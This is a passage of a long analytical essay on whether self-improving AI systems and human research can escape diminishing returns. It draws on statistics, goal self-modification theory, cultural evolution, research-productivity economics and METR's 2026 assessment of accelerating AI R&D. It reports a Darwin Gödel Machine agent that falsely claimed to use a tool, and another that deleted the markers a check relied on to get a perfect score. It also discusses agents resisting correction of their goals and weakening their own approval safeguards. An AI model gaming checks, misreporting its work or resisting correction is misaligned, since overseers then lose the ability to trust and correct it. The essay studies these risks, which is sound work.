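Suppose the current version of an agent solves 50 per cent of tasks and a changed version would solve 52 per cent in the long run. Each version attempts its own random sample of n tasks. By convention, researchers allow a 5 per cent chance that a change with no effect will look significant, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of tasks needed for each version is about

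n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent target. With success rates of 0.50 and 0.52, n is about 9,800.

| Improvement from 50 per cent | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |

These numbers are valid only if the tasks are independent. Ten bugs in the same project may all require the same skill, so they may provide less evidence than ten unrelated bugs.

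Testing both versions on the same tasks helps, because then only the tasks on which their results differ matter. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, a typical edit changed the result on about 13 of 58 tasks. At that rate, about 4,400 shared tasks would be enough to detect a two-point improvement. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, enough to detect an improvement of about six points with the same reliability.

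Even a large test can let through many useless changes if useful ones are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 20 raise its success rate by two percentage points and the rest do nothing, and it tests each change on 9,800 tasks per version. About 16 of the useful changes will pass, but about 25 of the useless ones will too, because 5 per cent of useless changes produce a false alarm and half of those look like improvements. About 60 per cent of the accepted changes will therefore have no effect.

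### Picking the best of many candidates

Choosing the version with the highest score makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose 50 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and each attempts 100 tasks. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of five points, so the highest score will be about 61 per cent. That version's apparent gain of 11 points will disappear when it attempts new tasks.

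Now suppose the 50 versions really do differ, with a standard deviation of two points around an average of 50 per cent. The best scorer then tends to be both good and lucky:

| Tasks per version | Apparent gain of the best scorer | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 4.6 points | 4.4 points |

Small tests still lead to some progress here, because the version with the best score is better than average. But an outer loop that relies on the original scores will overestimate that progress and may keep building on a version that scored well by luck. Retesting the top-scoring version on fresh tasks gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

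Small tests also let slightly harmful changes through. If an outer loop tests the old and new versions of an agent on 100 tasks each and keeps the new one if it scores higher, it will accept a change that improves the agent by one point about 53 per cent of the time, and a change that makes it one point worse about 42 per cent of the time. If harmful changes of this size are about 1.3 times as common as helpful ones, they cancel out the improvements, much as they do near the drift barrier.

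Doubling a population halves the smallest benefit that selection can act on, but halving the smallest improvement that a test can detect takes four times as many tasks. This is because selection tests a mutation again every generation. A neutral mutation that spreads through an entire population of N individuals takes on the order of N generations to do so, which involves about N² births. A self-modifying system could also retest its changes, but each test would use more resources.

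### When the test rewards the wrong thing

A change can also raise a score by exploiting a flaw in the test. New tasks correct for luck, but they don't help if the same flaw affects them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes reported using a tool when they had not. The researchers had the system try to fix this and scored its attempts with an automatic check that relied on markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, which disabled the check without solving the original problem.

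A longer search is more likely to find an exploit like this. If one edit in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a run of 80 edits has about an 8 per cent chance of finding one, and a run of 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. If the exploit raises the score by 20 points and honest improvements raise it by one or two, the outer loop will favour the agent with the exploit and its descendants, even if no agent intended to cheat.

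The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (preprint, September 2026) identifies the quality of feedback and independent validation as central constraints on self-improving systems. It concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. It also finds that studies have not shown improvement that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates.

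The survey's other central constraint is that updates interact. A new memory tool and a new planning method may each help on their own but do harm together, much as one gene's effect can depend on another in epistasis. Ten updates form 45 pairs, so the number of tests grows quickly even when testing only pairs.

### When would an agent change its own goals?

An agent that can rewrite its code may also be able to rewrite its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would do so. In its example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

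Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it currently expects a utility of 0.6 from each move, but would get only 0.1 a move by its original standard once it stopped trying to win. It discounts each later move by a factor of γ = 0.9, so 1 point on every move is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Everitt and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
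|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | by its current goal, assuming that it will act as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | by its current goal, taking into account how it will act | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal and may do so by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone because its future self would play badly if the goal changed. Its value of 1.5 is the sum of 0.6 for the present move and 0.9 for all later moves, after discounting.

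The researchers prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goal in every situation it actually reaches. The proof extends an earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain, to agents that break ties arbitrarily. The Gödel machine behaves similarly, since it can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful according to its current one.

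The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, knows what each modification will do, and has beliefs and goals that do not depend on the modifications. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to imperfect agents and finds that harm from self-modification can grow exponentially if the agent does not always choose the best action. This happens because the agent discounts future losses. Suppose the chess agent accepts any option within 0.1 of the best total value. A loss t moves away counts for only 0.9ᵗ of its full size, so the agent may accept a modification that loses 0.1/0.9ᵗ at that point. By 44 moves away, this loss exceeds 10, the most that the agent could lose.

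A stable goal is also a disadvantage if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If the function is meant to change as the agent learns more about what its designers want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it try actions that seem inferior, even though it needs this exploration to discover mistakes in its picture of the world.

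### Changes that make learning unreliable

Self-modification can also undermine an agent's ability to learn from evidence. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a system that learns a rule from examples and can enlarge the family of rules it chooses from. They measure a family's size by its VC dimension, which for yes-or-no rules is the largest number of examples that the family can fit under every possible labeling.

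Suppose the system classifies numbers according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. Polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. With degree 2, the system can fit any labels on three examples. If it raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can reach degree 999, which is enough to fit any labels on 1,000 examples. If the labels come from coin tosses, the system will make no mistakes on those examples but will be right only half the time on new ones.

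Wang and colleagues prove that a system can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all rules it can reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family of rules separately is not enough, because infinitely many single-rule families, each with a VC dimension of zero, can together contain every possible rule. If the combined dimension is infinite, no change to the training method can restore the guarantee.

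They propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new family must lie within a reference family that has a fixed maximum VC dimension K, and the error on n separate validation examples must fall by more than 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε allows for chance:

ε ≈ √[(K + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where δ is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, K is 100 and δ is 0.05, then ε is about 0.10 with 10,000 validation examples, so the error has to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, a fall of just over two points plus τ is enough.

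This allowance is so large because it covers every rule in the reference family at once. The system can therefore compare many candidates on the same validation examples without being misled by one that scores well by luck, as long as it fixed the reference family and thresholds before seeing those examples. But the number of improvements is limited. If the initial error is 40 per cent, the best rule in the reference family has an error of 10 per cent and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 30 changes.

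These results assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, but a real agent's changes may affect which data it sees next. Wang and colleagues also analyse only one kind of change at a time. An agent that changes several parts at once would need a limit on everything those parts can do together. Their proof that self-modification destroys learnability assumes that the system can always enlarge its family and that its utility function rewards size for its own sake. Even without a guarantee for all possible data, learning may still succeed on real data. Large neural networks often generalize far better than worst-case theory predicts.

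*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to human oversight. Human feedback is also a limited set of examples, so an agent that has enlarged its family of rules without limit might satisfy every correction it receives and still behave badly in new situations. This is a theoretical argument rather than a finding about existing agents.

The two conditions also work only while they remain in force, and an agent that can change how it approves modifications may gain in the short term by weakening them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the conditions unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce them, or requiring any change to the approval procedure to preserve the limit on reachable rules. This last option would need its own safeguard, which leads to a regress that they do not claim to have solved.

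## Does research escape diminishing returns when people or AI systems guide it?

People changed the procedures behind their own behaviour long before computers could. They teach, copy and experiment, and each generation starts with much of what earlier ones worked out. Biologists use "culture" to mean information that passes between individuals through social learning. Its variants spread or die out, so culture evolves alongside genes, and science is part of it. If any evolving process could avoid the diminishing returns that slowed Lenski's bacteria, one in which people choose what to try next seems a good candidate.

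### Culture as a second evolving system

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (Borg, Buskell and colleagues, 2022) describes how cultural evolution differs from genetic evolution. A child gets genes from two parents but can learn from any number of people, including strangers of the same age. An idea can change many times within one lifetime, and it can die out while everyone who held it lives on. New variants may come from reasoning as well as from copying errors, but people need not understand a practice for it to work. For example, communities that eat cassava have developed ways of preparing it that remove its cyanide-releasing substances, although the purpose of each step is far from obvious.

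In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman reject two common explanations for humanity's success, that human culture accumulates improvements and that people copy each other faithfully, because other animals do these things too. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a piece of her mother's fungus with her to start a new colony. Ants have done this for millions of years, and the fungus they farm has become genetically different from its wild relatives. Humpback whales learn songs from each other, and the songs become more complex as they spread.

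Morgan and Feldman argue that these animals lack open-ended scope. The ants' inheritance concerns fungus and the whales' concerns song, while people can pass on recipes, laws and mathematical proofs. They suggest that human culture may be open-ended because people can hold a long series of nested steps in mind. Even making porridge involves fetching a pot, measuring the oats and heating the milk, and each of these has steps of its own. If there is no fixed limit to the sequences people can learn and rearrange, there may be no limit to what their culture can contain. This part of the argument is hard to test, because humans are the only living species with an open-ended culture and are unusual in many other ways.

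Borg and colleagues also think that only human culture is open-ended, and they ask how it became so. They distinguish whether traditions build on earlier ones from whether there is a limit to where this can lead, since a tradition can accumulate improvements for a long time and still be bounded. In their account, human culture started out bounded and became unbounded through feedback with genes. Cooking made food easier to digest, which may have allowed larger brains and smaller guts to evolve. Making tools favoured tolerance of others, a better memory and language, which in turn made further inventions possible. People also built dams, roads and schools, which created new problems for culture to solve.

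Human culture has been called "evolved open-endedness" because one open-ended process, genetic evolution, produced another. Feedback explains well why human culture grew, but it doesn't show whether the limit on that growth disappeared or only moved further away. The record of a few million years could look much the same in either case.

### When problems and solutions grow together

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulated a society whose problems evolve along with its technology. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and longer strings are more complex. The effectiveness E of the technology is 1 minus the number of single-digit edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. If S is the length of the problem string and T the length of the technology string, the society's resources are

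R = S × E − T × (1 − E)

Suppose the technology is 1011 and the problems are 1001. One digit in four is wrong, so E is 0.75 and R is 4 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 2. If the society then takes on a longer set of problems, 10011, the technology is still only one edit away, so E rises to 0.8 and R to 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.2. A society can therefore gain by taking on more problems if its technology already nearly solves them.

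With more resources, the society can make more attempts to change either string by removing, flipping or adding a digit. Two settings, one for technology and one for problems, control how strictly it selects these changes. It keeps every change when a setting is 0, and only those that make the technology fit the problems better when the setting is 1.

About 98 per cent of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. With almost no selection, the technology and problem strings drifted apart and every society collapsed. With almost nothing but selection, many runs got stuck with strings of about 11 digits, because technology and problems fitted each other so well that hardly any change was an improvement. Societies survived most often when selection was set to 0.95 for technology and 0.80 for problems, but even then only about 11 per cent lasted the full 10,000 generations.

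Winters and Charbonneau identify three conditions for open-ended growth. First, random changes must keep disturbing the fit between technology and problems. Second, selection must be strong enough to restore the fit, and must do so mainly by adding digits. This is likely because there are more ways to lengthen a string than to shorten or alter it. Third, resources must grow, since a society that can make only a few attempts will rarely find a useful addition. Once these conditions are met, growth can speed itself up.

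The 98 per cent figure depends on which settings the researchers chose to run, so it does not estimate how often real societies fail. They also assumed that each additional problem raises the possible resources by the same amount, without limit, so the model cannot show whether the real world would allow unlimited growth. It does show that growth can remain rare even when possible resources have no upper limit.

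### Do ideas get harder to find?

Human technology still produces novelty, but keeping it improving at the same rate has taken more and more research effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could pay for. They divided the percentage rate of improvement by this number to get research productivity.

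Computer chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, the research effort behind the doublings rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, and research productivity halved about every ten years. The economists estimate that research productivity in the American economy as a whole has halved every 13 years.

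The main objection is that percentages are the wrong measure. A chip's transistor count that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. Research effort had risen only 18-fold, so each researcher was adding roughly 165,000 times as many transistors. Bloom and his co-authors used percentages because influential theories of economic growth had assumed that a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Their data are strong evidence against that assumption.

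### A model of research that feeds on itself

Jones had introduced an equation in 1995 that can express both measures:

dA/dt = kA^φL^λ

A is the level of technology or capability, L is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries help produce new ones and negative if they mostly use up the easy ideas. The exponent λ is below 1 if additional researchers tend to duplicate each other's work.

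If λ is 1, the figures for chips imply that φ is about 0.8. In that case, as A grows, absolute progress per researcher (kA^0.8) rises while percentage progress per researcher (kA^(−0.2)) falls. The critics' and the economists' descriptions are therefore both consistent with the same curve.

So far, L has depended on how many people society trains and pays. Suppose instead that AI systems do the research and that twice the capability provides twice the research effort. This is plausible if A measures how efficiently AI software runs, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. L is then proportional to A, and with suitable units the equation becomes

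dA/dt = kA^(φ+λ)

The sum φ + λ decides the outcome. In the following table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.2 a year, so all three versions start out growing at 20 per cent a year:

| φ + λ | Solution | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.1t)² | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 1 | e^(0.2t) | 2.7 | 6.0 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.1t)² | 4.0 | 100 | infinite at year 10 |

With a sum of 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so progress slows but never stops. With a sum of 1, every doubling takes about three and a half years. With a sum of 1.5, the first doubling takes almost three years and each later one about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into ten years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before the ten years are up, but it may first describe a period of very rapid growth.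 People who expect an "intelligence explosion" usually have such a period in mind.

Declining research productivity does not rule out an explosion. For chips, φ + λ is about 1.8, well above the threshold. No explosion followed, because people did the research, and research effort grew only 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip grew three-million-fold. An explosion depends on whether better technology produces enough additional research, and AI could make that happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

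The answer may also differ between kinds of software. When φ is below 1, λ + φ exceeds 1 exactly when λ/(1 − φ) does, and researchers can estimate this ratio from past progress. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), the research institute Epoch AI estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish confidently whether either ratio is above or below 1.

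### When experiments are scarce

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not build more data centres. Take the version with a sum of 1.5, made up of φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose there is only enough computing power to keep up with research effort of 4. Nothing changes for the first five years. After that, additional AI researchers have no experiments to run, L stays at 4 and the equation becomes

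dA/dt = 0.8 × √A

A now reaches about 13 after nine years instead of 100. After 20 years it reaches 64, whereas before it became infinite at year 10. Once computing power is the limit, only φ matters, so the explosion would still happen only if φ alone were greater than 1. If the supply of computing power grew exponentially, A would eventually do so too, at twice the rate in this example, but its growth would then depend on how fast data centres and chip factories could add computing power.

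This example assumes that thought cannot replace experiments at all, but a clever researcher may learn more from a small experiment than a careless researcher learns from a large one. If research effort is AᵃC^(1−a), where C is the fixed supply of computing power, the decisive sum becomes φ + aλ. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, growth is explosive if a is above 0.5 and slows down if a is below 0.5.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. They found that the two seemed to be good substitutes when they measured the total computing power available for research, but found hardly any substitution when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. Only the first result would permit an intelligence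 explosion, so the dispute depends largely on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in large models.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the work that researchers could look for the first part of this feedback in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In its account, the final stage, in which models build and train their successors, is still in the future. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 a few months later.

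Engineering is only part of research, so a large gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain overall. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, a project takes 56 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8. Kwa (2026) instead considers the amount of code produced. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. His conclusion holds only if the new code is as useful per line as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

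Companies' own assessments have also been hard to verify. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and where Kwa works, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

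METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 key employees. Their report of 5 November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is the most detailed outside evidence so far. They estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

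METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's August statement, which concerned only the effect of AI.

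Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for themselves. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reported that users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. If they were accurate and everyone had become 12 times as productive, overall progress would have risen only with the 0.24th power of labour, since 12^0.24 is about 1.8. So either the employees greatly overestimate their gains or something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments, is already holding research back.

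METR looked for limits on algorithms, computing power and data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. However, its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result. It also warns that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

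Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's explanation from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, which is some protection against a misleading summary, but readers have to take the argument about bottlenecks largely on trust.

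### Will it explode or slow down?

Mowshowitz thinks the report points to rapid acceleration. By his naive extrapolation, systems that improve themselves without human help may be less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. Several forecasters had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is a reason to take fast forecasts more seriously, but about a year of data is little to extrapolate from.

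Sceptics question whether AI progress has accelerated much. In May 2026, METR reported that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours. The psychologist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model completes tasks of this length only half the time, and that the tasks all involve software. He also cites a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam, in which Mythos was not far above the existing trend on a broader index of capabilities.

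Naam's graph showed only what was public at the time. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on released models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise not changed. METR's estimate includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, which is why it is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5. The unreleased models make a single jump less plausible, although outsiders cannot test them.

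In *Brakes on an Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave a different reason to expect slowing. He argued that much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from painstaking work on training data, and that improving a general model is much messier than raising one score. On this view, AI can speed up the parts of research that are easy to specify, while the rest takes as long as before. METR's findings partly support this, since staff told METR that AI mainly assists people rather than contributing on its own, with some signs that this will soon change. But assistance alone seems to have raised the pace considerably, which shows the limits of Lambert's argument.

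Test scores can also make AI agents look more useful than they are. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Newer models may do better, but the finding shows that work can pass a clearly specified test and still fall short of what experts would accept.

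Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, a doubled pace doesn't show whether φ + λ is above or below 1, because AI assistance may have raised research effort only once, as a new instrument does. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a single doubling of effort would double the percentage growth rate, but if effort then stayed constant, the growth rate would fall back to its old level by the time capability had quadrupled. An explosion requires each improvement in the models to add enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. A pace that kept rising over several generations of models, while computing power grew no faster than before, would be evidence of this.

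## Which limits of evolution would bind a self-modifying general intelligence?

A self-modifying general intelligence would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and to rework its own code, weights and scaffold. Unlike an evolving population, it could plan a change before making it. It could also try the change in a simulation and return to a backup if the change failed. It could merge changes from several copies of itself, or abandon its old design and build a new one. The table gives a verdict on each limit and shows whether that verdict depends on evidence from existing systems or only on argument.

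| Limit on evolution | What would help most | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for viable intermediate steps | planning, backups | removed where the system can predict the combined effect of several changes, weakened elsewhere | evidence from engineering and coding agents |
| Lack of foresight | planning, simulation | weakened | argument; evidence from agents is mixed |
| Small gains lost in noise | simulation | weakened | argument from statistics |
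| Competition between improvements | merging | weakened | evidence from coding agents |
| Dependence on old designs | redesign from scratch | weakened | evidence from engineering |
| Hard search problems | planning, in some cases | left in general | argument, partly from an unproved conjecture |
| Fixed source of variation | redesign of whatever proposes the changes | weakened | evidence from neural networks |
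| Limited environment | simulation | weakened for practice, left for unknown facts | evidence from artificial worlds; argument for unknown facts |
| Extinction | backups | weakened | argument |

### What foresight can and cannot do

A planner can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, whereas selection cannot favour a harmful change because it will help in the future. A redesign that made a system 20 per cent more productive but took up all its working time for 30 days would make up for the lost work after 150 days of use and yield a net gain from then on. A population of bacteria in Lenski's flasks that stopped dividing for 30 days would disappear, even if the pause would have let it grow faster afterwards.

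Planning helps a self-modifying system only as far as it can predict the effects of its changes. If it knows what A and B do together, it can write both and avoid the valley in the two-gene trap, but if it guesses wrong, it has to proceed by trial and error, much as a population does. The coding agents of 2025 were often in that position. In He's analysis, their edits fixed the failures that had prompted them no more often than chance would predict.

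Simulation lets a system run more tests, which helps it detect small gains, but it can also add errors. If a simulator overrates one kind of change by two percentage points, a million simulated tests will remove almost all the random error but none of the bias. The system would then confidently adopt changes that do slight harm. A simulator also contains only what its builders know or its data imply, so although it can provide endless practice at flying a known aircraft, it cannot reveal an unknown property of a new alloy.

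Asexual bacteria can't combine useful mutations that arise in different cells. Merging addresses this problem, and coding agents that share discoveries between branches have already partly overcome it. But changes that help separately may do harm together, so combinations still need testing.

Redesign can free a system from an old layout, as when engineers rebuilt the genome of *E. coli* to use fewer codons. The rebuilt bacterium grew more slowly, which shows that a new design may lose unnoticed advantages of the old one. A self-modifying system would also have to stay compatible with the programs, machines and people that rely on it, unless it could redesign them too.

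Some search problems would remain hard. A system that can read how all the parts interact would quickly solve some of the landscapes on which evolution takes exponentially long. But most computer scientists think no method can quickly solve all of the hardest search problems, and if they are right, this limit would hold however intelligent the system is. The system could still settle for a good solution instead of the best, as engineers usually do.

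A self-modifying system can gain new variation by changing the process that proposes its modifications. Networks kept learning when researchers reset their least useful units, and reinforcement learning remained effective for longer when it preserved variety. These are modest changes to existing designs, so they are only weak evidence about a system that redesigns how it generates proposals.

Backups protect against extinction only if they fail independently. If each of ten copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. If one shared fault has a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting all ten, that probability rises to about 0.1 per cent. The system must also recognise when it needs a backup. If a bad change damages its evaluator, it may judge the damaged version to be better and keep using it.

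### The case for escape

The statistician Irving John Good made the classic argument that machines could escape evolution's slow pace. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

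This conclusion also requires that each machine can improve on itself enough to keep the process going. A machine could surpass every human designer and then find only a few more improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as the central open question. If each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, self-improvement stalls. If AI merely joins a world economy in which many agents already reinvest their gains, growth speeds up gradually. An explosion requires the system to turn its own gains into further gains quickly, without waiting for, say, new chip factories.

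Yudkowsky supports the optimistic view by arguing that an engineer can design many interdependent parts at once, whereas natural selection has to add them in sequence. By his formula, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. For humans, with 25 years to a generation, that is about 22,000 years. If part B works only alongside part A, selection cannot favour B until A is common. A machine with ten parts, each useful only after the previous one has spread, would therefore take some 220,000 years, plus the time needed for the right mutations to occur.

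Yudkowsky's main example is the wheel. A freely rotating part is highly efficient, and one exists in ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier. But evolution has produced very few others, because a partly formed wheel is rarely useful. Engineers can imagine the whole wheel and correct its faults before building it.

Yudkowsky also thinks intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve during human evolution. By the dates he uses, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If improvement had been getting much harder, he argues, the later interval should have been much longer. This is weak evidence because it concerns a single lineage, and brain size and stone tools are rough measures of intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection on brains may also have become stronger,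 but he argues that this could not hide a sharp fall in the value of each mutation.

History better supports the claim that design can be much faster than evolution. In the dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a sceptic who has not yet seen what humans will do guesses that brains might have a 50 per cent speed advantage over natural selection. Aircraft and computers show that this guess was far too low. Even *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* accepts that artificial minds could have designs that evolution could never produce. Its objection to an intelligence explosion is that great insights depend on earlier discoveries, so even Einstein needed to be born at the right time.

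Yudkowsky's comparison gives good reason to expect that an intelligent system would cross fitness valleys that trap evolution, but much less reason to expect that it would keep getting better at crossing them. In the Hyperagents experiments, evolved editing procedures gave a head start on a new task, but programs that started from scratch had nearly caught up after 200 iterations.

### Can an algorithm find a use that nobody listed?

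Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can be generally intelligent or produce truly open-ended evolution. Their argument extends Kauffman's claim about the adjacent possible from biology to computers:

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
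3. An algorithm can only derive what its starting categories and rules already contain, at least implicitly.
4. Algorithms therefore cannot find truly new uses, although organisms can.

The argument is flawed because a system can find uses for an object without having a list of them. For example, a robot that tries to crack a coconut against every object in a room may discover that an engine block works. Similarly, no program can tell in every case whether another program will stop, but a program can find many that do by running them.

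Roli and colleagues anticipate the robot example and reply that the robot would not know which properties to look for, and that a solution with several steps might give no sign of progress until the last one. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it for this second reason, which also makes blind search very slow for both crows and robots. But a robot that can predict what a hard edge does to a shell has less need to search blindly.

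Roli and colleagues would object that such predictions come from categories the robot already has. Neural networks do not start with an explicit list of categories, but Roli and colleagues say that the training data and objective supply one implicitly. If that implicit list includes everything a network could ever learn to represent, the limit constrains the network very little. The alphabet also limits what English books can contain, but it allows more books than anyone could write. To preserve the contrast between organisms and machines, Roli and colleagues would have to show that organisms do something no computation could reproduce, and the lack of a list does not show this.

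Current systems do find unintended uses for things. For example, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by deleting the markers that a check relied on. Roli and colleagues could call this a new combination of old elements. But by that reasoning, nothing a computer did could count against their claim, because every output follows from some program and its inputs.

Their argument about goals is stronger. They hold that organisms have needs because they maintain themselves, whereas an algorithm pursues only what its designers have specified. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, repeats the point, and AlphaEvolve illustrates it, since a person has to supply the scoring function. A related claim is that the actions of AI systems do not arise from the history of their internal organization. One commenter in an online discussion, *Thoughts on paper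 How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replies that a language model's weights and context already record such a history. That is a fair answer about memory but not about goals, because a diary also records a history without having any goals.

A better reply is that a system can pursue many new aims in the service of a goal it did not choose. People did not choose to feel hunger or curiosity, but hunger led them to farming and curiosity to astronomy. A fixed goal that can be fully satisfied may still end novelty, but that is a limit on the evaluator rather than on algorithms in general. Roli and colleagues also concede that a formal model can always be extended to include a new behaviour, although no extension will include every new behaviour. A system that kept extending its own model might always be incomplete, as people are.

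### The price of programmability

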